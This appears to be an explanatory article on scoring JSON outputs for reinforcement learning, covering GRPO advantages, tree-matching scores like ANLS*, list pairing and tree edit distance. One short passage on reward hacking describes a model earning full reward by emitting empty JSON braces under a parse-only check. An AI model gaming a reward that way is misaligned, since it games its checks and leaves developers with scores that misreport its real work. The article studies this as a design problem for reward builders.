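# Partial credit for structured outputs in reinforcement learning: tree matching and step rewards bounded by the final answer

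## Structured outputs, rewards and reinforcement learning

A structured output is text from a language model that must follow a machine-readable form, such as a JSON object, a call to a software tool or an XML document. Developers train models to produce such outputs partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest score is 1 for a fully correct output and 0 for anything else, which is crude for a long object that may be mostly right. Partial credit gives such an object a score in between, usually by comparing it piece by piece with a correct one. When the model works through several steps before answering, a related problem is how to reward good steps without letting them outweigh a bad answer.

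### JSON as a tree

JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) is a common text format for passing data between programs. Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, the internet standard for the format, defines four simple types of value (strings, numbers, true/false and null) and two types that contain other values. An object is an unordered collection of names, usually called keys, each with a value. An array is an ordered list of values. Here is an invented invoice in that form:

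```json
{
  "vendor": "Acme Ltd",
  "date": "2026-03-01",
  "items": [
    {"name": "bolt", "qty": 10},
    {"name": "nut", "qty": 20}
  ]
}
```

Objects and arrays can contain other objects and arrays, so the invoice forms a tree. The outer object is the root. Its vendor and date keys each lead to a single value, while items leads to an array of two smaller objects with two keys each. The single values are the leaves, and this invoice has six of them. *A Conflict-Free Replicated JSON Datatype* (2016) also describes JSON as a tree, with objects and arrays as the two kinds of branch node.

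The keys can go in different places in the tree. *JEDI* (Hütter, Augsten and colleagues, 2022), a paper on measuring the distance between two JSON documents, gives every key its own node, while the formal model in *JSON* (2017) puts the keys on the branches. The invoice has 17 nodes in the first representation and 10 in the second, which will matter for any method that scores an output by counting wrong nodes. Order also matters in arrays, though not in objects. Swapping vendor and date leaves the object unchanged, but swapping the bolt and the nut formally produces a different array, even though an accountant would probably see the same invoice.

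Another program usually reads this text, and small differences from what it expects can cause failures. An accounts system that looks up the key "vendor" finds nothing if the model wrote "supplier". Bray requires any program that generates JSON to follow the grammar strictly, but even grammatical text can cause problems. When an object contains the same key twice, many programs keep only the last value, while others report an error.

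*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since succeeded by newer ones, could extract data from 35 PDF documents into JSON. Of the 210 attempts, 103 produced no valid output. Of those, 31 failed because of a trailing comma, which JavaScript accepts but a strict JSON parser rejects.

Valid JSON can still be wrong. On a set of sports results, 27 of 30 outputs were valid, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. Ferguson and colleagues attribute the low pass rate to their handling of arrays, which penalized structural discrepancies in the nested athlete records even where the individual values were largely correct. The pass rate therefore depends heavily on how partly correct answers are scored, and a different scoring method could have given the same outputs a much higher rate.

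Constrained decoding can enforce an output's form, but getting the values right still depends on the model and therefore on its training. In this mode, the provider blocks any next token (a chunk of text, often a word or part of one) that would break the required form. This doesn't prevent the model from giving the date on an invoice as the tenth of March when it is the first. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their experiment with the providers' own versions of constrained decoding, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, partly because every provider rejected the schema for résumés. (A schema specifies which keys and types an object must have.)

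### Training with an automatic checker

Structured output is easy to check automatically, and *SO-Bench* (2025) describes it as a natural testbed for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program computes the reward without a learned judge. Bay and Yearick (2026) describe the training loop in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The model answers one prompt several times, a checker marks each answer, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make the answers with good marks more probable. The trainer then moves on to other prompts. The checker may compare final answers for mathematics, run tests for code, or apply a parser or a schema for structured tasks. In *RL-Struct* (2025), for example, one term of the reward is 1 if a standard JSON parser can read the output and 0 if it cannot.

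The loop can only strengthen answers the model already sometimes produces. This limitation may have affected the *SO-Bench* experiments, where a small model with 3 billion parameters gained less from its own sampled outputs than from imitating the outputs of stronger models. *SO-Bench* conjectures that the small model's ability was capped.

Much current work of this kind uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without the second model and uses the average reward of the group of attempts as its yardstick. If a group has $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

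$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token of an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. As Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, explain, a reward above the group mean makes the attempt more likely in future and a reward below it makes the attempt less likely. The division by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages in groups whose rewards barely vary, an effect that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes for questions the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

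Suppose one attempt in a group of four is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their population standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct attempt an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. This matches the general result in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) that, with right-or-wrong rewards, a correct attempt's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct attempts, which is √3 here. With two correct and two wrong attempts, the advantages are +1 and −1, so each correct attempt is reinforced less than when only one is correct.

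Now suppose all four attempts earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0, so each attempt's advantage would be 0/0. Implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator, as *AgentMath* (2025) does, which makes every advantage exactly 0, and the group produces no update. The same happens if all four earn 1 or all four earn 0.6, because the advantage depends only on differences within the group.

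Bay and Yearick call such groups silent, and they are common. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent attempts is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a 5% success rate and four attempts, that is 81% of groups. Bay and Yearick also applied the formula to a public collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. At a group size of 4, 59% of prompts would give no signal; at 8, 44% would. These figures are for mathematics and one fixed model, so they are weak evidence about the rate for JSON extraction. However, the formula applies to any task with a right-or-wrong reward, and the success rate may start out low when the output is a long object with many places to make a mistake.

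When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the group produces no update, because each attempt is compared with the group's mean. Other forms of reinforcement learning need not have this problem, and it can be addressed without changing the reward. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards prompts whose attempts are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes replacing the group mean with a fixed reference, so that a correct attempt always has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. A group of four failures then produces an update that pushes the model away from all four. Neither method distinguishes a nearly correct answer from a hopeless one.

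### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and it can be all-or-nothing. For example, a model that reads a scanned invoice and writes out an object might receive 1 if the object equals the gold object (the correct answer on file) and 0 otherwise.

A process reward, or step reward, is a reward for an intermediate step. The same model might receive 0.1 for locating the table of items on the page before it writes any JSON. A trajectory is a complete attempt, from the prompt through any intermediate steps to the final answer. *DeepSeekMath* tried both forms of reward with GRPO. In the process version, a learned model scored the end of each reasoning step, and the trainer normalized these scores across all the steps in the group. Each token's advantage was the sum of the normalized scores from that token onward.

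Sullivan and Koller prove that, under mild assumptions about how the trainer runs GRPO, an outcome reward also acts as a kind of step reward whenever several attempts in a group begin with the same words. The shared opening is in effect a step, and its reward is the average outcome of the attempts that start that way. If two attempts open identically and only one ends in a correct invoice, the opening gets a reward of 0.5. This step reward is based on the final answers, unlike a separate reward for finding the right table, which can conflict with the reward for the final answer.

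Partial credit is a reward between 0 and 1 that rises with the share of the output that is correct. For example, an object with three of its six leaves right might earn 0.5. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) describes a training system for chains of model calls that gives partial credit for keys. The system gives a full bonus when the output's keys match the expected keys exactly, and otherwise a share based on the Jaccard index, which is the number of keys the two sets share divided by the number of distinct keys across both. If the expected keys are vendor, date and items and the model writes vendor, date and total, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. Because the index compares only field names, an output with the right keys could still contain nonsense, so the system also has a second language model judge whether the free-text contents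 follow from the prompt.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. A model rewarded only for parseable JSON could answer every invoice with an empty pair of braces and score 1 each time. *RL-Struct* has other reward terms, including one for structure, that would make this less rewarding. Sullivan and Koller describe learned process reward models as particularly susceptible to reward hacking, and methods that estimate step rewards from outcomes as less susceptible.

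This can happen without any intent on the model's part, because training reinforces whatever outputs score well. *TRUER* (2026) gives an example from training without a gold answer, where the majority answer in a group counts as correct. If 18 of 32 attempts share one wrong answer and 10 give the right one, the 18 get reward 1 and the 10 get reward 0. GRPO then makes the wrong answer more likely, and repeated updates can entrench it.

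### A partly correct invoice

Return to the invoice from Acme Ltd, with its order for 10 bolts and 20 nuts, and treat that object as the gold object. Suppose the model produces this:

```json
{
  "vendor": "Acme Ltd",
  "date": "2026-03-10",
  "items": [
    {"name": "nut", "qty": 20},
    {"name": "bolt", "qty": 12},
    {"name": "screw", "qty": 5}
  ]
}
```

The JSON is valid and uses only keys the schema expects. The vendor is correct. The date is well formed but nine days too late. The entry for nuts is correct, though it comes first here and second in the gold object. The entry for bolts has the wrong quantity, and the gold object has no entry for screws.

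An all-or-nothing reward gives this output 0, even if the checker ignores the order of the items, because the date, the bolts and the screws are still wrong. An empty object and a page of unparseable text also get 0, as does an invoice whose only error is the date. If these four outputs form a group, their rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from them, although a reader could easily rank most of them.

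A reward that gave these four attempts different scores would provide a useful training signal if it ranked them sensibly. This is difficult because the scoring rule has to specify which item in the output corresponds to which item in the gold object, and whether 12 bolts in place of 10 is half right or wrong. It also needs a penalty for the screws, or the model could earn credit by listing every part in the catalogue. Different matching rules give the same output quite different scores.

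Deciding how to reward the steps that lead to the answer is also difficult. The model may have found the right table on the page and then misread a digit in the bolt row. Rewarding the first step seems fair and might help the model learn to find tables. But if that reward is too large, an attempt with better steps and a less accurate invoice can outscore one with worse steps and a more accurate invoice, and training will favour the worse answer. A developer who wants to train on invoices like this one therefore has to decide how much to reward the output and how much to reward the steps that led to it.

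## Scoring a nested object by matching its keys, lists and values

One way to grade the invoice from Acme Ltd is to compare the vendor and date in the model's object with those in the gold object, pair the lines for bolts in the two lists, and count the values that agree. Recursive tree matching automates this by pairing the two trees level by level from the root and adding up the scores of the paired leaves. Researchers have built several versions, mostly to evaluate models and sometimes to train them.

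### The recursive algorithm

*ANLS* (Peer, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024) defines a score of this kind, ANLS\*, for models that read documents. ANLS\* extends Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity, an older measure for strings and lists, to objects and to any nesting of objects and lists. The pseudocode below follows the paper's definition but omits its rules for null values and for questions with several acceptable answers.

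```
match(gold, pred) returns (score, size):

  both are single values:
      return similarity(gold, pred), 1

  both are objects:
      score = 0, size = 0
      for each key found in either object:
          if the key is in both:
              s, n = match(gold[key], pred[key])
          else:
              s, n = 0, number of leaves under the key
          score = score + s
          size  = size + n
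      return score, size

  both are lists:
      for each gold item i and predicted item j:
          s[i,j], n[i,j] = match(gold[i], pred[j])
          table[i,j] = s[i,j] / n[i,j]
      pairs = one-to-one pairing with the highest total in table
      score = sum of s[i,j] over pairs
      size  = sum of n[i,j] over pairs
              + number of leaves in all unpaired items
      return score, size

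  anything else (such as a list where gold has an object):
      return 0, the larger of the two leaf counts

final score = score / size
```

Each call returns the credit earned and the number of leaves that could have earned credit. For the invoice, the first call compares two objects across their three keys. The vendor and date keys hold single values. The items key holds a list in each object, so the program compares every gold item with every predicted item before deciding which to pair. A leaf that appears in only one of the two objects increases the number of leaves but earns no credit.

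### Comparing single values

For strings, ANLS\* uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. If $g$ is the gold string and $p$ the predicted one, their similarity is

$$\mathrm{sim}(g,p) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LD}(g,p)}{\max(|g|,|p|)}$$

where the bars denote length. Any similarity below 0.5 becomes 0. "Hello Wolrd" is two edits away from "Hello World" and both have 11 characters, so it scores 0.82. "Nut" and "bolt" share a final t, which would give them a similarity of 0.25, and the threshold removes this accidental credit.

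ANLS\* also treats numbers as strings, which gives some odd results. Peer and colleagues point out that 0.199999999 scores 0 against 0.2. On the invoice, 12 bolts in place of 10 would score 0.5, but so would 90 bolts, because each is one character off. The date that is nine days late would score 0.8, while a date exactly one year late would score 0.9. With these leaf scores, the invoice scores 5.3 out of 8, or 0.66.

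Edit distance is a reasonable way to score a misread character but a poor way to score a wrong quantity. *Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes an open-source library of the same name that offers other comparisons for numbers. One is $1/(1+|g-p|)$, which gives 12 bolts a score of 0.33 and 90 bolts about 0.01. An identifier such as an invoice number probably needs an exact match, since a nearly correct one may refer to a different invoice.

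ANLS\* penalizes both missing and invented keys. An object with one of its two gold keys missing scores 0.5, and an object with both keys correct and an invented third scores 0.67. If the gold value is null, meaning the document doesn't contain the answer, any other answer scores 0. ANLS\* ignores a key that the gold object lacks if the model leaves its value null. Where the gold object has a value, a blank and a wrong answer score the same, so the model never loses points by guessing instead of leaving the value blank.

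The invoice calculations from here on use exact-match leaves, which score 1 if equal and 0 otherwise.

### Pairing the items in a list

The invoice has two gold items and three predicted ones. This table gives the number of matching leaves, out of two, for each combination:

| Gold item | Predicted: nut, 20 | Predicted: bolt, 12 | Predicted: screw, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bolt, 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| nut, 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

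The best one-to-one pairing puts bolt with bolt and nut with nut, which gives three matching leaves, and the vendor is a fourth. If the program paired items by position instead, it would compare the gold bolt with the predicted nut and the gold nut with the predicted bolt. Neither pair has anything in common, so only the vendor would match, and the model would lose credit for three correct leaves because it listed the nuts first.

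Finding the best pairing is called the assignment problem. Both gold items can be paired in only six ways here, but two lists of 20 items can be paired in more than two billion billion ways. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing without trying them all. It turns the scores into costs, then repeatedly adjusts whole rows and columns of the table until a pairing with zero cost appears. Changing every entry in a row by the same amount changes every complete pairing by that amount, so their ranking stays the same.

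The time needed grows with the cube of the list's length, so doubling a list multiplies the work by about eight. This is seldom a problem for a single invoice, and Drchal expects the lists in most outputs to be short enough for the running time not to matter. However, a program must first fill in the table. For two lists of 100 items, that takes 10,000 comparisons, each of which may involve nested lists with their own tables.

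The pseudocode ranks pairs by the fraction of their leaves that match, rather than the number. When items differ in size, it can therefore rank a good match between two small items above a larger number of matching leaves elsewhere. All the items on the invoice have two leaves, so both criteria give the same pairing.

Training requires many more comparisons than evaluation. In *Web-Scale Script-Based Scribes*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) present SCRIBES, which uses GRPO to train models to write scripts that extract facts from web pages. Each fact is a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as (bolt, quantity, 10). The trainer runs each script on up to 13 similar pages from one website and compares the extracted triples with the correct ones on every page. With eight attempts per prompt, one prompt can require solving about a hundred matching problems.

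For evaluation, Liu and colleagues solve the assignment problem exactly. In training they use a greedy shortcut. The program scores all possible pairs, sorts them from best to worst, and accepts each pair unless one of its members is already taken. On the invoice this gives the same answer as the Hungarian algorithm. It can go wrong when the best single pair blocks two good ones, as in this invented case:

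| Gold item | Predicted X | Predicted Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The greedy method pairs A with X, which leaves B with Y, for a total of 0.9. The best pairing is A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.6. The greedy total is always at least half the best total, because each pair the method accepts can block at most two pairs in the best pairing, and neither of those scores higher than the accepted pair.

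Liu and colleagues also stop each evaluation after 60 seconds. If the program hasn't finished, it estimates the rest of the score from the average of the matches so far. This estimate is probably too high if time runs out during pairing, because the greedy method accepts the best pairs first.

The reward compares characters, so it takes little compute but only roughly captures meaning. Liu and colleagues compared it with a version in which a language model judges each matched pair. Across ten baseline systems, the two scores had a correlation of 0.957 but differed widely in level, with one system scoring 39.6 out of 100 on characters and 20.9 from the judge. The correlation suggests that the reward ranks whole systems well. But GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, and a correlation between system averages is little evidence of how well the reward ranks eight scripts for one website.

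After training on the annotated pages, a model with 32 billion parameters received a judged score of 28.1 on unseen websites. The untrained model scored 19.4 when given two worked examples and up to three tries. Further training on automatically labelled pages raised the trained model's score to 33.2. The experiments vary which pages count toward the reward and where the labels come from, but they all give partial credit, so they don't show how much this contributed to the improvement.

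### What the denominator penalizes

The invoice has four matched leaves. The gold object has six leaves and the model's object has eight, and there are at least four reasonable things to divide by. The last two columns of this table give the amount that one extra mistake adds to the denominator:

| Divide by | Invoice score | Omitted leaf | Invented leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold leaves (recall) | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
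| Predicted leaves (precision) | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two counts (F1) | 4/7 = 0.57 | ½ | ½ |
| Union of leaves | 4/8 = 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

Recall is the share of the gold object that the model got right, so the screws don't lower it. Precision is the share of the model's object that is right. An object with only the correct vendor would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.17. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals the number of matched leaves divided by the average number of leaves in the two objects. The union counts each paired leaf once, whether or not its value is right, plus every leaf that appears on only one side. Dividing the matched leaves by the union gives the same score as precision on the invoice, because the model left nothing out.

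A wrong value under the right key adds one to all four denominators, so F1 and the union differ in how they treat omissions and inventions. Each counts half as much as a wrong value under F1 and the same as a wrong value under the union. ANLS\* divides by the union. *Extract-0* (2025), which describes a small model trained to extract information from documents, uses an F1-type score for lists: twice the total similarity of the paired items, divided by the number of predicted items plus the number of gold items.

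Some rewards measure only recall, usually as one part of a larger score. In *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026), which describes a document-parsing model, the largest part of the reward is the average text similarity over all the gold text elements, so every element the model misses lowers it. A recall-based reward also needs a way to discourage additions. The formatting tests in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) measure only recall, so the reward includes a separate penalty to keep a model from raising its score by styling every line on the page.

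Scores that penalize both omissions and inventions can still differ in what they count as an omission or an invention. Suppose the model had written the nuts correctly but listed 5 screws in place of the 10 bolts. The pseudocode above would pair the screws with the bolts because nothing else remains, count two wrong leaves, and give the list 2/4. Object Aligner doesn't pair items that have nothing in common, so it would count one matched item, one missing item and one extra item, and give the list 1/3. A developer can also configure it to ignore missing or extra items in a particular list.

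### How much each leaf is worth

ANLS\* gives every leaf equal weight, wherever it is in the tree. On this invoice, each leaf is worth an eighth of the score. If the invoice had 100 lines, the vendor would be one leaf in 202, and getting it wrong would lower the score by about half a percentage point. That seems too small a penalty for a mistake that could send the payment to the wrong company.

Object Aligner averages at each level instead. With its default weights, the vendor, the date and the list of items each count for a third of the invoice's score, however long the list is. The list has three slots (two matched items and one extra), and each item has two values, so the quantity of bolts counts for 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/18, of the score. If list order is ignored and values must match exactly, the invoice happens to score 0.50 this way too. Correcting the date would raise the score by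 0.33 and correcting the quantity of bolts would raise it by 0.06, whereas either correction would add 0.125 under equal weighting.

The better scheme depends on the task. Averaging by level keeps the few fields at the top from being outweighed by the many below, but adding a layer of nesting to a schema can reduce the weight of everything beneath it, even when the information is the same. Counting leaves avoids this problem but lets long lists dominate the score.

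One type of document can also lower the score of a whole benchmark. Ferguson and colleagues report that models got 4.6% of all fields right in *ExtractBench* when every field in an invalid output counted as wrong. Financial reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supplied 84% of the fields, and no model produced a valid output for any of these reports. Without them, the figure is 28.0%.

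Explicit weights let the developer decide how much each part of the object counts. In Object Aligner, they're part of the schema. If the quantity on each line had three times the weight of the name, the line with the wrong number of bolts would score 0.25 rather than 0.5. *LitXBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting experiments from scientific papers, gives measurements a weight of 0.50 because they matter most, process conditions 0.20, and materials and microstructures 0.15 each. The scores therefore depend on judgments about the task. Drchal cautions that an intermediate score ranks outputs from worse to better and isn't a literal fraction of correctness.

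### Records that refer to one another

Some objects contain references between their parts. Suppose the invoice gave each item an identifier, and a separate list of discounts referred to items by those identifiers. The bolts are item 1, the nuts are item 2, and the discount applies to item 2. A model might number the nuts 7 and the bolts 8, and apply the discount to item 7. The two invoices mean the same thing, but a comparison of values would mark both identifiers and the reference as wrong.

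Object Aligner handles this with what Drchal calls referential alignment. The schema marks which fields are identifiers and which refer to them. The program first pairs the records while ignoring their identifiers, then uses the pairs to map one set of identifiers to the other, here 1 to 8 and 2 to 7. It counts a reference as correct if it matches under this mapping.

This fails when two records are identical apart from their identifiers. Drchal's example has two engineers named Dave, one mentored by Alice and the other by Carol. The program gives every record a label and repeatedly updates it from the labels of connected records, until the two Daves have different labels because their mentors do. The method is fast but can't distinguish every pair of graphs. It also falls back on ordinary fields when records refer to others in the same list or when lists refer to each other in a circle.

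Drchal tested referential alignment on synthetic descriptions of organizations. He renumbered 100 correct graphs five times each, and all 500 copies scored exactly 1. With alignment switched off, they averaged 0.738, so a perfect answer lost about a quarter of its credit on average because of the renumbering. He then damaged another 100 graphs in six ways, making 5,400 pairs. The score separated intact copies from damaged ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.996 (roughly the chance that an intact copy outscores a damaged one), compared with 0.835 without alignment. These tests show that alignment works as designed on data Drchal generated for the purpose.

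It is less clear whether referential alignment makes a better reward. Drchal used the score with GEPA, a program that repeatedly has a language model rewrite a prompt and keeps the versions that score well, without changing the weights of the model being prompted. On the hardest synthetic task, with the larger of two Gemma models, prompts optimized with referential alignment scored 0.963 and prompts optimized without it scored 0.754. On SciERC, a set of computer science abstracts, the scores were 0.451 with it and 0.452 without. Drchal measured all of these with referential alignment on, which could favour the prompts optimized that way, though he reports that independent measures on the real datasets showed differences in the same direction.

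In those runs GEPA also received a written list of corrections. GRPO would get only the score, so Drchal's runs without the list are a closer comparison. Without the list, the advantage on the hardest synthetic task shrank to 0.622 against 0.599, while on biomedical sentences converted to graphs it was larger, at 0.391 against 0.280. Referential alignment may therefore help reinforcement learning on some tasks, but results from prompt optimization alone are not enough to establish that.

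### Omitted and invented values

A single match score can fail to distinguish leaving out a value from making one up. Ferguson and colleagues separate these errors by recording whether each field is present, explicitly null, or missing from the output. If the gold invoice has a vendor and the model's object has no such key, the error is an omission. If the gold object has a null discount and the model writes 5%, the error is a hallucination, or invented value. A developer may want to penalize the two differently, because an omission loses information while a hallucination can introduce a false figure into the accounts.

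*ExtractBench* uses a language model to pair the items in lists of objects. The model receives both lists and returns the matched pairs, the gold items that the output missed, and the predicted items with no counterpart. It can match "ABC Corp" with "ABC Corporation" as the same borrower, which an exact comparison can't. But the model is slower than the Hungarian algorithm and may return different matches for the same lists, so it is less attractive for a training reward that a program has to compute thousands of times.

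Ferguson and colleagues tested the models on five schemas with between 12 and 369 keys. Output length here is the average number of tokens in the gold object:

| Documents | Schema keys | Output length | Valid outputs | Fields passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 12 | 3,416 | 90% | 12.5% |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 883 | 67% | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 16 | 25,366 | 39% | 20.8% |
| Résumés | 31 | 3,222 | 62% | 18.4% |
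| SEC reports | 369 | 24,418 | 0% | 0% |

The credit agreements were easier than they look in the table. Two of the six models couldn't accept documents that long, but the other four produced valid output in all 40 attempts, and 84% of fields passed.

Ferguson and colleagues call the number of keys the dominant predictor of failure in one place and the length of the output in another, but five schemas are too few to settle which it is. The research papers needed slightly longer outputs than the SEC reports, yet 39% of their outputs were valid, so length alone doesn't explain why none were valid for the SEC reports. Among the four smaller schemas, the pass rate doesn't consistently fall as the number of keys rises either. Newer models may well do better on the large schema, but the result still illustrates a problem for training. If every output is invalid, a score that begins by parsing the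 JSON is 0 for all of them.

### Near-identical items, misplaced values and ordered lists

Suppose an invoice lists 10 bolts for the north depot and 20 bolts for the south depot, and the model swaps the two quantities. The program finds two wrong quantities if it pairs the items by depot, or two wrong depots if it pairs them by quantity. Four of the six leaves match either way, so the score is the same and doesn't show which field the model got wrong.

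Because the algorithm maximizes the total score, it also gives credit for coincidental matches. If the model had written "washer, 10" instead of "bolt, 10", the algorithm would pair the two and give half credit because the quantities match. *Extract-0* limits this by counting only pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold.

Another remedy is to pair items using only the fields that identify them. In *STAR-OPD* (2026), a model reads product reviews and extracts the target, the aspect, the sentiment and the phrase that expresses the opinion. The program grades opinion phrases by approximate overlap, so a small change in where a phrase begins or ends could change which items are paired. It therefore ignores the phrases when pairing items and grades them afterwards. If a review contains two opinions with the same target, aspect and sentiment, the pairing is a tie, and the program could compare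 each phrase with the wrong one and mark both wrong when both are right.

A correct value under the wrong key can score lower than a missing or incorrect value. If the model had written "supplier" instead of "vendor", a program that requires identical keys would count one missing leaf and one extra leaf, and the invoice's score would fall from 4/8 to 3/9, or 0.33. If the model had left the vendor out or named the wrong company, the score would have been 3/8, or 0.38. The lower score for the wrong key may be fair if another program depends on that key, but it seems harsh as a measure of how well the model read the page.

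Object Aligner can pair keys that are similar but not identical. By default, any similarity above zero is enough, and only the values count toward the score. "Vendor" and "supplier" both end in r, which is enough under Drchal's formulas to pair them here and give the renamed key full credit. A developer who needs exact keys would have to change the settings. Tree edit distance can treat the renamed key as a single edit, which is stricter than giving it full credit but more lenient than requiring an exact match.

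Order matters for some lists, such as the steps of a plan, and ANLS\* ignores it in all of them. Object Aligner lets the schema specify it for each list. In an ordered list, the program accepts only pairings that keep the items in sequence, so no two pairs may cross. With a correct order of 1, 2, 4, 3, this gives the following scores:

| Model's list | Order counts | Order ignored |
|---|---|---|
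| 1, 4, 2, 3 (two neighbours swapped) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 3, 4, 2, 1 (reversed) | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 4 (last item dropped) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The swap scores 0.60 because only one of the two swapped items can keep its match. The other counts as both missing and extra, leaving three matches in five slots. Dropping an item lowers the score less because it creates only one empty slot. That may be reasonable for a ranked list, but the developer would need a different penalty for a safety checklist, where a skipped step could be worse than two steps in the wrong order.

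## Scoring a nested object by tree edit distance

Recursive matching gives credit for a value only if it is at the same path as in the gold object. Suppose the model copies the invoice from Acme Ltd perfectly but wraps it in an outer object under the key "invoice". None of the gold keys is at the top level, so the score is 0. Tree edit distance is the lowest total weight of the node insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into another. Here it counts only two mistakes, the extra object and the extra key.

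### Computing the distance

Deleting a node moves its children up to its parent, which is why the extra wrapper adds so little to the distance. Inserting a node does the reverse, so the new node can take over some of its parent's children. *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing* (Paaßen, 2018) gives a small example. A root a has children b and e, and b has children c and d. Turning this tree into a root f with a single child g takes at least five edits. One five-edit sequence relabels a as f, deletes b and c, relabels d as g, and deletes e.

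A program can find the distance without trying every sequence of edits. It compares two forests, which are ordered lists of trees, and looks at the first root in each. Call the forests $F$ and $G$ and their first roots $x$ and $y$. The program can delete $x$, insert $y$, or match the two and relabel $x$ if necessary. If it matches them, the trees under $x$ must become the trees under $y$, and the rest of $F$ must become the rest of $G$. The distance is the cheapest of the three options:

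$$D(F,G)=\min\begin{cases} c(x,-)+D(F-x,\;G)\\ c(-,y)+D(F,\;G-y)\\ c(x,y)+D(F_x,\,G_y)+D(F',\,G')\end{cases}$$

Here $c(x,-)$, $c(-,y)$ and $c(x,y)$ are the costs of deleting $x$, inserting $y$ and relabelling $x$ as $y$. $F-x$ is $F$ with $x$ deleted and its children moved up, $F_x$ is the list of trees under $x$, and $F'$ is $F$ without its first tree. If one forest is empty, the distance is the cost of deleting or inserting everything in the other. In the simplest version, every edit costs 1 and matching two identical labels costs nothing.

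The same smaller forests recur, so the program stores their distances. Kaizhong Zhang and Dennis Shasha's 1989 algorithm works this way, and its worst-case running time for two trees of $n$ nodes grows with $n^4$. *An O(n^3)-Time Algorithm for Tree Edit Distance* reduces this to $n^3$. *Breaking the Cubic Barrier for (Unweighted) Tree Edit Distance* (2021) goes below $n^3$ when all edits cost the same, but notes that a substantial improvement is unlikely when costs differ. These differences don't matter for a short invoice, but for an output with 5,000 nodes, $n^3$ is 125 billion, and a trainer has to score every attempt in every group.

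### From distance to similarity

A reward needs a score that rises with quality, and seven edits are a lot for a small object and very few for a large one. The usual solution is to divide by the size of the larger tree, as in Tree-Edit-Distance-based Similarity (TEDS):

$$\mathrm{TEDS}(T_a,T_b)=1-\frac{\mathrm{EditDist}(T_a,T_b)}{\max(|T_a|,|T_b|)}$$

Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes (2019), in *Image-based table recognition*, introduced TEDS to score models that convert pictures of tables into HTML. Each table is represented as a tree with nodes for the header, body, rows and cells. Inserting or deleting a node adds 1 to the edit distance. Replacing one cell with another also adds 1 if they span different numbers of rows or columns, and otherwise adds between 0 and 1 depending on how much their text differs.

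Zhong and colleagues compared TEDS with an older metric, which listed pairs of neighbouring cells and counted exact matches, by damaging correct tables in two ways. When they shifted 90% of the cells in the first row, the older metric's score was still nearly 80%, while TEDS fell by 60%. When they changed 10% of the characters, the older metric's score fell by more than 70%, while TEDS stayed at about 90%. They chose both kinds of damage to expose known weaknesses of the older metric, so the tests are better evidence that it is flawed than that TEDS is a good metric.

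Dividing by the size of the larger tree can make the score negative. Suppose one tree is a chain of five nodes, each the only child of the one before, and the other is a root with four leaves, all with the same label. At most two nodes in each tree can be matched, because any two nodes in the chain are ancestor and descendant, and no two leaves are. The distance is therefore 6 (three deletions and three insertions), and the similarity is −0.2. *LIFT* (2026), a paper on recovering tables from text, divides by the sum of the two sizes instead. This score can't be negative, because deleting one tree and inserting the other takes no more edits than that sum. However, it compresses the scale, so two trees of the same shape score at least 0.5 even if they have no labels in common.

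### Unordered objects and ordered arrays

Standard algorithms treat a tree as either entirely ordered or entirely unordered, but JSON mixes unordered objects with ordered arrays. Hütter and colleagues designed the JSON Edit Distance (JEDI) to handle this mixture when finding near-duplicates in databases. In their example, two records describe the same film, but one stores the cast as an object with the keys Han and Leia and the other stores it as an array. One also has "title" where the other has "name". The records have 11 and 9 nodes and are five edits apart.

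In JEDI, each node has at most one partner, ancestors must correspond to ancestors, and partners must be of the same type, so the key "bolt" can't match the value "bolt". Array items must match in order, while the keys of an object can match in any order.

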